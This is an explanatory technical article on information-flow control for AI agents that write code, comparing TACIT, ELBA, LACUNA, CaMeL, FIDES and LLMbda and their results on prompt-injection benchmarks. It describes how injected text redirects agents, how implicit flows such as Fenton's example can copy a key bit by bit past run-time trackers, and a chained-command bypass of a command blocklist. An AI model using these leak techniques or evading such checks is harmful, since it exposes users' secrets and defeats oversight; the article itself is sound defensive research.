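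The type system cannot express this as simply. An inspector could add a cast operator that relabels `overdue`, but Volpano and colleagues warn that their theorem does not hold for a language that includes one. The same operator could also relabel the whole customer file.

The repaired log raises a different problem, because whether the script writes "post failed" depends on the dashboard's reply to a request that contains the key. Typing therefore rejects the log message. With self-composition, the result depends on how the inspector models the dashboard. If the reply is modeled as the same in both runs, the verifier can prove the log safe. If the reply may depend on the key, the verifier will find a pair of runs in which the right key succeeds and a wrong one fails. The inspector can't determine from report.py which model is correct.

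Translating the script into Volpano and colleagues' language could hide a leak to the agent's context. That language has no runtime errors, so a simple translation would treat every `days_late` field as a number and have no output to the context. But the real script can print an error message that quotes a bad field. The inspector has to include that message as an output or prove that the conversion on line 5 can't fail.

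### Checking an agent's plan before it runs

These proofs become easier if the agent writes in a small language designed for checking. Meijer (2025), in *Guardians of the Agents*, proposes that the agent write its whole plan as a list of tool calls before it reads any outside data. The plan runs only if a checker approves it. Text in an email can't add a step, because the agent wrote the plan before opening the email. An instruction planted in a tool's description could still affect the plan, which is one reason to check the plan.

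In Meijer's example, the policy forbids data returned by `fetch_email` from reaching the body of a `send_email` call addressed outside the company. He suggests checking this with CodeQL or Semgrep. Passing the check would show that the plan has no forbidden path, subject to the limits of taint analysis. It wouldn't prove noninterference, because a plan could still reveal that a particular email is in the inbox by sending a fixed message only when it is there.

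Meijer also proposes using provers to check what a plan does. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, and the plan deletes every text file. This plan satisfies the requirement that those two files be gone, so to reject it, the requirement also has to include that all other files remain. Similarly, if report.py is only required to send the count to the dashboard, a plan that also sends the records to a stranger would satisfy the requirement. To reject that plan, the requirement also has to include that no other data be sent.

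Meijer proposes requiring the agent to supply a formal proof that its plan is safe, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. He made the same case in a 2026 talk, *I've never seen anything scarier than an LLM with tool calls*. The article describes a design and reports no experiments.

Li, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *ACE*, built and tested a system that works in a similar order. One language model writes a plan in a restricted form of Python, based on the user's request and without information about the installed apps. A second step matches each operation in the plan to an app. The system then checks the flows and runs each app in its own container, a restricted environment with only the permissions the app needs.

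The flow check resembles the typing rules. Each app has a clearance, such as financial or personal, and may receive only data that its clearance covers. Anything an app returns gets the app's label, because the app could have used any information it was cleared to see. The checker adds the label of each branch condition to the statements inside the branch, and repeats the analysis of a loop until the labels stop changing. In one example, a plan loads bank details with a financial app and passes them to an email app that has only a personal clearance. The checker rejects the plan before anything runs.

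A plan for report.py would also fail. An app that counts late payers needs clearance for the customer records, so its result would carry the label C, and the dashboard couldn't receive it.

Li and colleagues have not proved that these rules guarantee noninterference. They say that they can offer "no formal guarantees on the soundness" of their privacy protection, because Python's behaviour is so complex, and they leave such a proof to future work. The published rules may have a gap that a proof would expose. They let an app's result replace a variable's old label, and they treat the statements inside an `if` as though they always run. Consider this plan:

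```
note = read_key()
weekend = is_weekend()
if weekend:
    note = read_greeting()
send(note)
```

Suppose only `read_key` handles secret data. The rules as written would give `note` a public label after the `if`, so the plan would pass even though it sends the key on weekdays. The implementation may combine the labels correctly, but a test without this pattern wouldn't show whether it does.

In the system's published tests on InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 prompt injection attacks, no attacker's app ran. The system used the expected app in about 60% to 85% of cases, depending on the language models. But these tests measured which apps ran, so they don't show that the flow check catches every leak.

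A purpose-built language with precise rules would make a proof more feasible. Garby and colleagues took this approach. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) instead have agents write programs in an existing language, whose type checker must accept each program before it runs.

Even a perfect check of a plan depends on assumptions about its tools. Li and colleagues assume that the user's request is trustworthy and that every app has the right clearance. Their containers keep apps apart, but an email app needs network access. If an email app with clearance for financial data secretly sends a copy of each message to its maker, the plan will still pass. Meijer's check has the same limit if it relies on a written description of what a tool should do and nobody has verified the tool's code.

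## Can a compiler reject leaking code before it runs?

A compiler can reject many leaking programs before they run if the language's types record what each piece of code can do, as well as what kind of data it handles. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents with TACIT, a system that uses the typed language Scala. The agent writes short Scala programs instead of calling tools one at a time, and TACIT runs a program only if it passes the type check. Agents connect through the Model Context Protocol, so existing ones such as Claude Code can use TACIT without modification.

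### Capabilities in types

A capability is an unforgeable program value that grants permission to perform an effect, such as writing a file. Under TACIT, a program that holds no capability for the network can't send a request. Older capability languages enforce such limits only while a program runs, but Scala can also record capabilities in types. If `f` is a file, a function that takes a piece of text and writes it to `f` has this type:

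```scala
String ->{f} Unit
```

`Unit` means that the function returns no useful value, and the braces list the capabilities it can use. A function whose type has no braces, such as `String -> Int`, is pure. It can compute a number from the text, but it can't write a file, send a request or print anything. The compiler itself works out which capabilities a function uses and rejects the function if its type doesn't allow one of them.

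Secret files reach the agent's program inside a wrapper called `Classified`. Its main method, `map`, applies a function to the contents and wraps the result again. The program can calculate anything from a secret, but every result stays wrapped because `map` accepts only pure functions.

Suppose an administrator has marked the billing folder as classified. This invented snippet does the counting in report.py. `countOverdue` stands for an ordinary function that takes the file's text and returns a number:

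```scala
val overdue = requestFileSystem("/billing") {
  readClassified("/billing/customers.csv")
    .map(text => countOverdue(text))
}
println(overdue)
```

The first line requests a capability for the folder, and that capability is valid only until the closing brace. `readClassified` returns the customer file in a wrapper. The function inside `map` uses no capability, so the compiler accepts it. `overdue` is a wrapped number.

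The program is allowed to print this number because TACIT sends printed output to two places. The user's terminal shows the actual count, say 17. The agent receives only `Classified(****)`, so the count never enters its context. If the user asks a follow-up question, the agent can still use `overdue` in its next snippet, but the capability for the folder has expired by then.

This snippet tries to do what line 12 of report.py does, which is to show the agent a sample of the file:

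```scala
requestFileSystem("/billing") {
  readClassified("/billing/customers.csv").map { text =>
    println(text.take(200))
  }
}
```

Printing requires a capability, so the function inside `map` isn't pure and the compiler rejects the snippet. In one of the benchmark programs, an agent tried to print a GitHub key in the same way, and the compiler's error included these lines:

```
Found:    (key: String) ->{x$1} Unit
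Required: String -> Unit
```

Here `x$1` stands for the capability to print. The program never starts, so it never opens the file. The agent receives the error and can try again.

The same rule stops the "busy month" leak. An `if` needs a plain true-or-false value, but comparing the wrapped count with 100 gives another wrapped value. The program can therefore branch on the comparison only inside `map`, where it can't print. This handles implicit flows without a program-counter label.

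A pure function can still fail, and its error message can quote the data, as the message from line 5 of report.py can. Scala can't sensibly forbid errors, because dividing by zero or running out of memory causes one, so TACIT contains them at run time. In the version that Odersky and colleagues used for one benchmark, the agent sees neither the message nor any other sign that the function failed. The user sees an empty result, which protects the data but makes mistakes hard to find.

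Full Scala has ways around these rules. A type cast can make the compiler treat a function as pure when it isn't, and reflection can make method calls that the compiler doesn't check. TACIT therefore compiles the agent's code in "safe mode", a subset of the language that bans unchecked casts, reflection and annotations that turn off checks. Safe mode also tracks changes to variables, so a function passed to `map` can't copy a secret into a variable outside the function. Code in safe mode can call only libraries that follow the same rules or that a person has marked as safe.

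With TACIT's published library, the agent could not finish the job of report.py, because the function that posts to a website takes plain text and the count is wrapped. Someone would have to add a trusted function that accepts the wrapped count and sends it only to the dashboard. The compiler would check only that the agent uses this function correctly.

### The leak trials

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a sample project with a folder of keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials. In another 11 trials, the user asked for the secrets, either directly or while posing as someone with authority. They ran all 131 trials with two models, once with the secrets wrapped and once with them as plain text.

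| Model | Kind of trial | Trials | Leaks with the wrapper | Leaks without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Injection | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Request for secrets | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Injection | 120 | 0 | 3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Request for secrets | 11 | 0 | 8 |

Without the wrapper, 98.5% of the trials with Sonnet and 91.6% of those with MiniMax were free of leaks. With it, every trial was.

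A result of zero leaks still leaves room for a small leak rate. If each trial leaks independently with probability p, the largest p that gives at least a 5% chance of seeing no leaks in 131 trials is

```
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/131) ≈ 0.023
```

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 2.3% for each model, and 24% for the 11 requests for secrets alone. The trials reuse the same tasks and injections, so they provide less evidence than 131 unrelated ones would.

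For Sonnet, the trials are weak evidence that the wrapper made a difference. If the wrapper had no effect, each leak would be equally likely to occur with or without it, so both of Sonnet's leaks would occur without it one time in four. All 11 of MiniMax's leaks would occur without it only about once in 2,000 times.

The test also counted a leak only if secret content appeared in the agent's output, so it could miss a hint, such as whether a key starts with a vowel. The type rule is the better reason to expect no leaks, because it applies to every program and input, including untested ones. The trials mainly check that the compiler and library apply the rule correctly.

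The wrapper didn't prevent useful work in these trials. Sonnet completed 99.2% of the 120 ordinary tasks with the wrapper and 83.3% without it, while MiniMax completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without. Odersky and colleagues suggest that Sonnet's 83.3% may be an artifact of the setup, because the model often ran out of turns or time. It also sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

TACIT was also tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark that measures whether agents finish tasks and resist prompt injection. Of 1,926 attacks on two models, one succeeded. In that attack, the user had asked for hotel A, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for hotel B in A's reviews. The agent booked hotel A but quoted the reviews, and the benchmark counted the mention of hotel B as a success for the attacker. The type system did not fail, because the policy allowed the agent to show reviews to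 the user.

### Labels that rise as the program runs

TACIT's published wrapper has only one level of secrecy, so it can't give the dashboard key and the customer records different labels. ELBA, Zhou and colleagues' Haskell system, can do so by reusing the existing LIO library.

Their approach, language-based agent control, puts the whole application in one typed language, including the code that calls the model. A call to the agent is an ordinary function call with an expected result type. If that type is a whole number, the agent's program can only calculate a number. A program that also deleted files would have a different type, because Haskell types show whether code performs input or output. ELBA can use Safe Haskell, a subset without the features that can hide such effects. An agent's program can call further agents, but only under the same restrictions or stricter ones.

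LIO keeps a current label for each computation, which covers everything the computation has read so far. In this invented example, C is again the label for customer data:

```haskell
job = do
  rows <- readCustomers    -- the current label rises to C
  writeLog "done"          -- LIO stops the program here
```

The program passes the type check, but LIO raises an error on the last line because the log is public. The word "done" contains no customer data, but LIO treats everything the program does after reading the records as if it might depend on them. This catches implicit flows but also blocks harmless messages.

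To avoid some of these errors, a program can read the secret inside a function called `toLabeled`. LIO runs the code inside it separately and returns the result in a labelled container, so the main program's label doesn't rise. The main program could then pass the labelled count to a trusted function and still write "done" to the log.

In ELBA, the compiler ensures that the agent uses only approved operations, and LIO compares the labels at run time. A leaking program may therefore compile, carry out several permitted actions and then fail. The failure can reveal information, as it did in the CaMeL retry loop that Garby and colleagues examined. ELBA automatically retries only after a type error, which occurs before the new program has called any tools.

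Zhou and colleagues prove that any property the type system guarantees for ordinary programs also holds for programs that call agents, provided each generated program passes the type check. Their theorem covers properties of sets of traces, so it can apply to noninterference. But it only carries over guarantees the language already provides, and for information flow ELBA relies on earlier proofs about LIO. The theorem also assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, which leaves out randomness.

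### Forced injections

Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA on the part of AgentDojo that simulates the Slack messaging service. All four models resisted all 105 attacks even with the label policies switched off, so the ordinary test couldn't show whether the policies worked.

They therefore modified ELBA, which uses separate subagents to read outside data, to make the injections succeed. Whenever that data contained the marker that begins an AgentDojo attack, the modified system removed the subagent's real task and gave the subagent only the data, including the attacker's instructions. They ran each of the 105 combinations of task and attack seven times, for 735 runs per model and setting.

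| Model | Attacks resisted without policies | Attacks resisted with policies | Tasks completed without policies | Tasks completed with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

This is a better test of the policies than the TACIT trials, because it doesn't depend on whether the model falls for an attack. The perfect score depends on how 29 of the 2,940 runs are judged. AgentDojo's scoring counted them as successful attacks because the agent had opened a fixed web address. Zhou and colleagues reviewed all 29 and found no leak or other violation, since the address carried no data and the policies forbid such requests after the agent has read anything sensitive.

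The policies also reduced how many tasks the agents completed. Under attack, the agents completed 40% to 48% of the tasks with the policies and 67% to 76% without them. Most of this drop can't be due to the attacks, because the policies had a similar effect when there were none. On the 21 ordinary tasks, the models completed 8 to 10 with the policies and 14 to 18 without them. CaMeL did worse with its own policies, completing 4 to 6, though ELBA took about three times as long to run.

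### Code written after seeing the secret

In TACIT, the main agent has to write the function inside `map` without seeing the data. If the customer file uses an unexpected date format, the function may fail, and the agent can't look at the file to find out why. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, address this problem by letting a program call a model in the middle of a calculation. For the customer file, the call could look like this:

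```scala
file.map(text => local.agent[Int]("count customers over 30 days late"))
```

Here `local` is a trusted model on the user's own machine. It reads the text and writes code suited to that file. LACUNA compiles this code at the point of the call, under the same rules as the surrounding program, so the code still has to be pure. If any line fails the check, none of the code runs.

The new code can depend on the secret, so a compiler error might include part of the secret. LACUNA would have to hide these errors from the outside model, as TACIT does with errors that occur inside `map`.

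Eight of 1,898 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against LACUNA, counting both models that Zhao and colleagues tested. They point out that the compiler can't stop an attacker who persuades the model to misuse a capability the task needs. An agent that must send email, for example, can send a planted message to any recipient the capability allows.

### What must be trusted

These guarantees depend on the compiler, and the part of Scala that tracks capabilities is still experimental. The underlying type system has machine-checked proofs, but Odersky and colleagues note that safe mode still needs its own. A mistake there could let code pass an impure function to `map`.

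The library that defines the wrapper must also be trusted, because the compiler can't check that it hides the contents whenever the agent prints a wrapped value. Some library modules use banned features internally, for example to store earlier results, and a programmer must check these by hand. Even a correct library can reveal more than users expect. TACIT's published interface returns a file's name and size as plain values, so the agent could estimate the number of customers from the size of the customer file.

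Somebody also has to decide which data to wrap. TACIT wraps files in the folders listed as classified, so a copy of the customer file in another folder would be ordinary text. In the AgentDojo tests, the interface for the travel tasks wraps hotel reviews because they may contain injections, but it returns the user's passport and credit card numbers as plain values. That suits a test of whether injected reviews can control the agent, but it would be a poor policy for keeping the user's details confidential. The compiler would enforce a policy suited to either purpose equally well.

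The type check doesn't cover what external commands do, and neither does taint analysis. If TACIT lets an agent run `python`, the compiler checks only the permission to start it. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox.

The second model may be the easiest part to get wrong. TACIT lets an agent pass wrapped text to a trusted model, for example to summarize a confidential report, and wraps the reply. The type system treats this call as having no side effects, although the text leaves the program. If the operator connects a hosted model that stores its inputs, that company receives the secret and the compiler does not reject the code. Text in the report can also cause the second model to write a false summary, which stays wrapped but which the user may believe. If the user pastes part of the real summary into the next message, the main agent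 will read it.

### Python and shell code

TACIT and ELBA require Scala or Haskell, but agents mostly write Python and shell commands. Zhao and colleagues concede that their guarantees don't carry over to the Python software that most agent frameworks are built on. A Python program can also call a model partway through, but no compiler checks the result first.

Odersky and colleagues argue that switching takes moderate effort. The reusable part of TACIT is about 1,000 lines of Scala, which one team can write for everyone. Each new set of tools needs an interface of a few hundred lines, about as long as the tool descriptions it replaces. Glama's directory page *TACIT* also lists a ready-made coding agent built on the system, so a team doesn't have to build its own.

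Models can write the required Scala reasonably well. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service conversations, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. Between 0.3% and 7.9% of their programs needed another attempt, and those needed fewer than 1.4 retries on average. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it. Odersky and colleagues think the small drop may be because some tasks are more natural to do in a shell.

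These figures measure how writing Scala affects the agents' performance, without the added difficulty of keeping secrets. The τ²-bench tools return plain data, so the agents never had to work around a wrapper. ELBA's results suggest that strict policies can hurt performance much more than the change of language does.

The results for LACUNA are also less encouraging. On τ²-bench, one model solved 76.0% of 392 tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls, a difference of about 55 tasks, though Zhao and colleagues describe the results as "on par". The compiler rejected 22.4% of that model's programs for the retail tasks and 89% of a weaker model's programs for the telecom tasks. LACUNA is also more demanding for a model than TACIT, so Scala itself may not be the main cause.

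Staying with Python and the shell has drawbacks too. A sandbox, like a list of approved sites, can't stop a leak in which every step is permitted, such as reading a customer file and sending its contents to the model. Rules that match the text of shell commands are fragile. Zhou and colleagues cite a March 2026 fault in Claude Code that let chained commands bypass its list of forbidden commands, because Claude Code checked only the first command in the chain.

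A team could reasonably use a typed system for jobs that handle secrets and leave other work in Python. The typed system would protect report.py only if someone rewrote the script in Scala or Haskell. An agent working through TACIT can still write the original Python script to a file, because the compiler treats the script, including line 12, as ordinary text and accepts it. The customer records then leak when somebody runs the script.

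## What can be tracked while generated code runs?

An interpreter can attach a label to every value a program handles and check the label whenever data is about to leave. If such an interpreter ran report.py, it would stop line 12 before the customer rows reached the agent's context. Ordinary Python doesn't keep labels, so this protection requires a special interpreter or a new language for the agent to write in.

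### Labels that travel with values

Data takes on a label when it enters the program from a source. After that, a run-time tracker needs a rule for computing with the data and a rule for releasing it. In the notation of the typing rules, where pc is the program-counter label, these are:

```
x = e      L(x) becomes L(e) ⊔ pc
sink(x)    allowed only if L(x) ⊔ pc ≤ L(sink)
```

L(e) is the join of the labels of all the values that e uses. Volpano and colleagues' type system gives each variable one label for the whole program, but here a variable's label changes with its contents. The fragment that stores the key in `note`, replaces it with "done" and then prints `note` therefore passes, because overwriting the key also removes the label K.

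A tracker also avoids many of the approximations that static tools need. It can observe which function `SENDERS[mode]` selected, which list item holds the key and which address line 9 is posting to. It can also follow `eval(command)`, because the interpreter has the new code's text by the time that code runs. This makes tracking a good fit for agents, which often write code in the middle of a run. Garby and colleagues point out that researchers chose run-time tracking for JavaScript because web pages also create code as they run.

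A tracker checks only the lines that run. Suppose report.py, without line 12, runs under a tracker every night for a month and the post never fails. Line 11 never runs, so the tracker never checks it, and the clean record doesn't show that the script would be safe in ordinary Python. If the company keeps the tracker on, it is still protected, because the tracker will stop line 11 the first time the post fails. But the script will then crash on a night when the post has already failed.

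### Fenton's example

A simple tracker can even be wrong about a run it has watched from start to finish, as the bank balance example in the first section showed. That example is based on one that J. S. Fenton described in 1974 and Denning later rewrote in conventional code. This version uses the count from report.py, which is secret, and prints to a public sink:

```
1  quiet = True
2  busy = True
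3  if overdue > 100: quiet = False
4  if quiet: busy = False
5  print(busy)
```

Here is what the tracker records when 120 customers are overdue and when 17 are:

| After line | `overdue` is 120 | `overdue` is 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | `quiet` is True, public; `busy` is True, public | The same |
| 3 | `quiet` is False, secret | Assignment skipped; `quiet` is True, public |
| 4 | Assignment skipped; `busy` is True, public | `busy` is False, public |
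| 5 | Prints True | Prints False |

In both runs, the tracker allows the output because the value is labeled public and is going to a public sink. But the output reveals whether the count exceeds 100. With 120 overdue, `busy` keeps its value and its public label because a secret caused the program to skip the assignment on line 4. With 17 overdue, `quiet` keeps its public label because a secret caused the program to skip the assignment on line 3.

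The second variable makes the leak much worse. If line 3 changed `busy` directly and the program then printed it, the tracker would detect the secret label and stop the program in one of the two runs. With two variables, both runs finish, so a program could put these lines in a loop and copy out an entire key, one bit at a time, in a single run.

A type checker would reject the program, because it examines the assignments on lines 3 and 4 whether or not they run.

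### The no-sensitive-upgrade rule

In 2009 Thomas Austin and Cormac Flanagan proposed a rule that stops such programs without examining the branch that doesn't run. It adds a condition to the rule for assignment:

```
x = e      allowed only if pc ≤ L(x), using the label x had before
```

The no-sensitive-upgrade rule prevents a program from changing a public variable inside a branch that depends on a secret. It has that name because it stops a variable's label from rising in such a branch.

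In Fenton's example, the tracker now halts the program on line 3 when 120 customers are overdue. When 17 are overdue, the program still finishes and prints False. An observer can tell these runs apart, so some information still leaks, which a termination-insensitive guarantee permits. This is still an improvement, because a halted program can't go on to copy the next bit in a loop unless something outside restarts it.

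The rule also halts harmless programs:

```
note = ""
if overdue > 100: note = "busy"
print("done")
```

Nothing leaks here, because the program never prints `note`. But at the second line the tracker has no information about what the program will do later, so it halts whenever the count exceeds 100. A developer who tests the script on a small customer file won't notice the problem. Giving `note` a secret label at the start fixes it. The assignment is then legal, and "done" still appears. An agent could add such labels, but it would have to work out which variables need them before a real run fails.

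### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies run-time tracking to code that a model writes. It divides the work between two models. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program and never reads outside data. The quarantined model reads untrusted text, such as emails, and returns values, but it can't call tools. CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter for a subset of Python.

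Girrens and Wang (2026) explain in *SPA* that CaMeL's labels record where a value came from and who may receive it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, but unlike TACIT's capabilities, they describe data and don't grant permission to do anything. Each tool has its own policy, which checks the labels before the tool runs. Girrens and Wang note that this allows detailed rules but makes the protection depend on somebody writing every policy correctly.

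CaMeL tracks some implicit flows. If a program sends an email only when a bank balance exceeds a threshold, CaMeL blocks the email, because the decision to send it depended on the balance. But Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch that runs, so a program like Fenton's can leak the balance. Among other faults, they found that CaMeL treated an untrusted value as trusted once it was inserted into a piece of text.

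The danger of the untaken-branch gap depends on who wrote the program. An outsider has little chance of getting Fenton's lines into it, because the privileged model writes the code before anyone reads the outsider's text. A model that intends to leak could simply write them. A careless model might write something like this:

```
message = "quiet month"
if overdue > 100: message = "busy month"
print(message)
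```

Programmers often set a default value and then override it. With 17 customers overdue, a tracker without the no-sensitive-upgrade rule prints the default, "quiet month", and with 120 it blocks the output. An observer can tell from either result which side of 100 the count is on. The rule wouldn't prevent this leak, because it also lets the first run finish and halts the second. The rule matters mainly against programs designed to leak a lot.

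*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes some of the difficulty to Python. Even the restricted subset has types that are known only at run time, errors that redirect the program, and reflection, all of which prevent strong guarantees about information flow. The paper recommends a purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple, explicit conditionals. Such a language would make it easier to check both branches before the program runs, but it wouldn't close the gap by itself, because Fenton's example needs only simple conditionals.

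In SPA, a system built by Girrens and Wang, a model writes a complete plan in a small language, and a checker traces both data and control dependencies through the plan before any tool runs. If the checker rejects the plan, the model doesn't get another try, which avoids the leak through CaMeL's retry loop. SPA also saves results with their labels, so a secret saved during one request is still marked as secret when a later request uses it.

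These checks reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to zero, but they also reduced the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because the checker rejected plans in which untrusted data influenced an action that requires trusted data. The drop is therefore mostly due to the trust rules, and a policy concerned only with secrecy might reduce task completion less.

### FIDES and explicit secrecy

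FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), tracks labels through an agent's conversation instead of through the lines of a program. The model reads the conversation so far and requests a tool call, and the result of that call is added to the conversation. Every message has a label. It is hard to tell which parts of the input influenced a model's reply, so the reply takes the join of the labels on everything the model read. A tool's result takes the join of the labels on the request, its arguments and any stored data the tool can read.

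A label can be the set of people who may read the data. If Ann, Bob and Cal may read one document and Bob, Cal and Dee may read another, only Bob and Cal may read a summary of both. Before a message goes out, FIDES can check that every recipient is in the set for its contents. For actions with serious consequences, it can also require that no untrusted data influenced the request.

With these rules alone, one confidential document in the conversation would restrict everything the agent did afterwards. FIDES therefore stores each restricted result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have an isolated model extract information from it. If the extracted information is only a yes or no, a policy may restrict it less, which is a form of relabelling.

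If an agent ran report.py as a tool, FIDES would treat the script as a single step. Under the general design, the printed rows would come back with the labels K and C, and the model would see only a variable name. FIDES checks the call that starts the script but does not separately check the request on line 9 or the log entry on line 11, which happen inside the script. Whoever sets up the tool has to declare correctly what it reads and writes.

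Costa and colleagues prove that the tracking enforces explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. Take a run that starts with stored data d, and let g be the function that repeats exactly the same steps on any other starting data. With pub for the public part of the data, as before, explicit secrecy requires that for every such run and every d′,

```
pub(d) = pub(d′)   implies   pub(g(d)) = pub(g(d′))
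```

Noninterference compares two real runs, which may take different branches, while explicit secrecy compares a real run with a replay of the same steps on different data. Suppose a program prints "busy month" because 120 customers are overdue. Replaying that step on a file with 17 overdue customers prints the same words, so the program satisfies explicit secrecy, even though a real run on that file would print nothing. A program that prints the number of overdue customers violates explicit secrecy because the replay prints 17 instead of 120.

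Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property because, once an agent had run a tool that may read secrets, noninterference would effectively ban it from using any tool with publicly visible effects. They accept that someone who sees the sequence of tool calls may learn a limited amount from the agent's choices.

That is reasonable for an agent that makes a few calls, but the definition sets no limit. The loop in the first section prints the whole key but still satisfies explicit secrecy, because each step prints a constant. Garby and colleagues similarly object that leaks through control flow can be efficient, and that the guarantee is weakest in systems where data can become code.

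With its policies on, FIDES stopped every real attack in its AgentDojo tests. Three attacks counted as successes under AgentDojo's scoring, but Costa and colleagues examined them and concluded that none was a real injection. Turning the policies on lowered the share of banking tasks completed with GPT-4o from 65.0% to 52.5%. These tests provide little evidence about secrecy, because FIDES hid data from the model only for being untrusted, never for being confidential.

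### Labelled conversations in LLMbda

LLMbda, pronounced to rhyme with "lambda", is the small language behind Garby and colleagues' noninterference theorem. A program can talk to a model and run the code that comes back. The conversation is part of the program's state and has a label of its own. The main operations are:

| Operation | What it does | Effect on labels |
|---|---|---|
| `send e` | Adds a message to the conversation | The conversation's label rises to cover everything in the message |
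| `recv` | Gets the model's reply and runs it as code | The code starts with the conversation's label as its program-counter label |
| `fork e` | Runs `e`, then restores the earlier conversation | The conversation gets its earlier label back, and the result of `e` keeps its own |
| `clear` | Empties the conversation | The conversation's label drops to the current program-counter label |
| `assert l e` | Checks a value before it is used | The program halts if the value's label may not flow to `l` |

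The rule for `recv` covers a case that static analysis handles badly. In the second section, an agent that had read the dashboard key wrote it into the script as a constant, and an ordinary analysis treats constants as public. In LLMbda, the conversation has the label K because it contains the key, so the code runs with K as its program-counter label. Every value the code computes then has at least that label, including the string containing the key, even though nobody marked it as secret.

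The same rule makes ordinary work awkward. If an agent shows the model three customer rows and asks for a script, the whole script runs with the label C, so a tool that sends only public data would refuse to send even the word "done". The agent can avoid this by using `fork` and `clear` to request the script in an empty side conversation. It can also show the rows to the model in a side conversation instead, so that the answer is labelled C but the main conversation stays public.

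Fenton's trick works on conversations too. In one of Garby and colleagues' examples, a program tells the model to remember that x is false. If a secret is true, the program sends a second message telling the model to set x to true. It then asks the model for x. When the secret is false, the program skips the second message, so the conversation keeps its public label even though the answer reveals the secret. LLMbda therefore applies the no-sensitive-upgrade rule, which halts the program if it tries to add to a public conversation in a branch that depends on a secret.

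### Noninterference with a random model

Because a model's replies vary, Garby and colleagues' theorem compares the probabilities of the possible results. Write ⟦pc ⊢ C, e⟧ₘ for the probabilities that an observer with label m would see when program e runs with conversation C. Results that look the same to this observer count as one. The probabilities can add up to less than 1, because the program may halt with an error or run forever. The theorem is called termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference:

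```
C₀ ~ₘ C₁ and e₀ ~ₘ e₁   implies   ⟦pc ⊢ C₀, e₀⟧ₘ ⌣ ⟦pc ⊢ C₁, e₁⟧ₘ
```

The sign ~ₘ means that two conversations or programs differ only in parts the observer can't see. The sign ⌣ means that the two sets of probabilities are compatible, meaning that some third set, with a total of at most 1, is at least as large as both of them for every result. This is true exactly when the larger of the two probabilities for each result, added up over all results, comes to at most 1.

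For example, suppose a program prompts a model for "yes" or "no" and returns the reply. The two replies are equally likely. If the reply is "yes" and a secret bit is 1, the tracker halts the program before it returns the reply.

| Result | Secret bit is 0 | Secret bit is 1 | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "no" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The larger values add up to exactly 1, so the program satisfies the property. The secret affects only whether the program finishes. If the program instead returned "yes" when the bit was 1 and "no" when it was 0, the larger values would add up to 2, and the program would violate the property.

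Garby and colleagues first tried comparing only the runs that finish, but found that this definition was wrong. The example suggests why, since among its finishing runs "yes" appears half the time when the bit is 0 and never when it is 1. The definition would therefore reject the program, even though the program leaks the bit only through whether it halts, which a termination-insensitive guarantee is supposed to allow.

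The property also limits how much a program can leak by halting. Let μ and ν be the two sets of probabilities, and let h(μ) and h(ν) be the chances that the program doesn't finish. Then

```
½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)|  ≤  (h(μ) + h(ν)) / 2
```

where the sum is over all results q. In the example, both sides are 0.25. If a program always finishes, the right side is 0, so changing a secret can't alter the probabilities at all.

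The proof uses an imaginary interpreter that skips secret work. Whenever a label rises above what the observer may see, this interpreter abandons the calculation and returns an empty placeholder. Garby and colleagues prove three facts about it:

- It produces each visible result at least as often as the real interpreter does, because it never gets stuck in the secret parts.
- It gives the same probabilities whatever the secrets are, because it never uses them.
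- Its probabilities add up to at most 1.

The imaginary interpreter's probabilities are therefore the third set that the definition requires. In the yes-or-no example, the interpreter skips the test of the secret bit and returns "yes" and "no" with probability 0.5 each, as in the last column of the table.

### The AgentDojo banking tests

To test the language, Garby and colleagues used it to write an agent called Randori. Like CaMeL, Randori writes a program before reading outside data and has a separate model for untrusted text. But it handles mistakes differently, by first trying the program on mock data and sending any errors back to the model. It then writes a final version and runs that on the real data, so errors from the real data never influence a new attempt.

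The banking part of AgentDojo has 16 tasks and 9 attacks. Garby and colleagues ran all 144 combinations three times with Randori. They also ran CaMeL with its policies off and on, but the table omits the CaMeL runs that didn't complete.

| Agent | Model | Tasks done, no attack | Tasks done under attack | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 281 of 432 (65%) | 430 of 432 |
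| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 257 of 432 (59%) | 432 of 432 |
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 96 of 135 (71%) | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 104 of 144 (72%) | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 70 of 233 (30%) | 231 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 148 of 357 (41%) | 357 of 357 |

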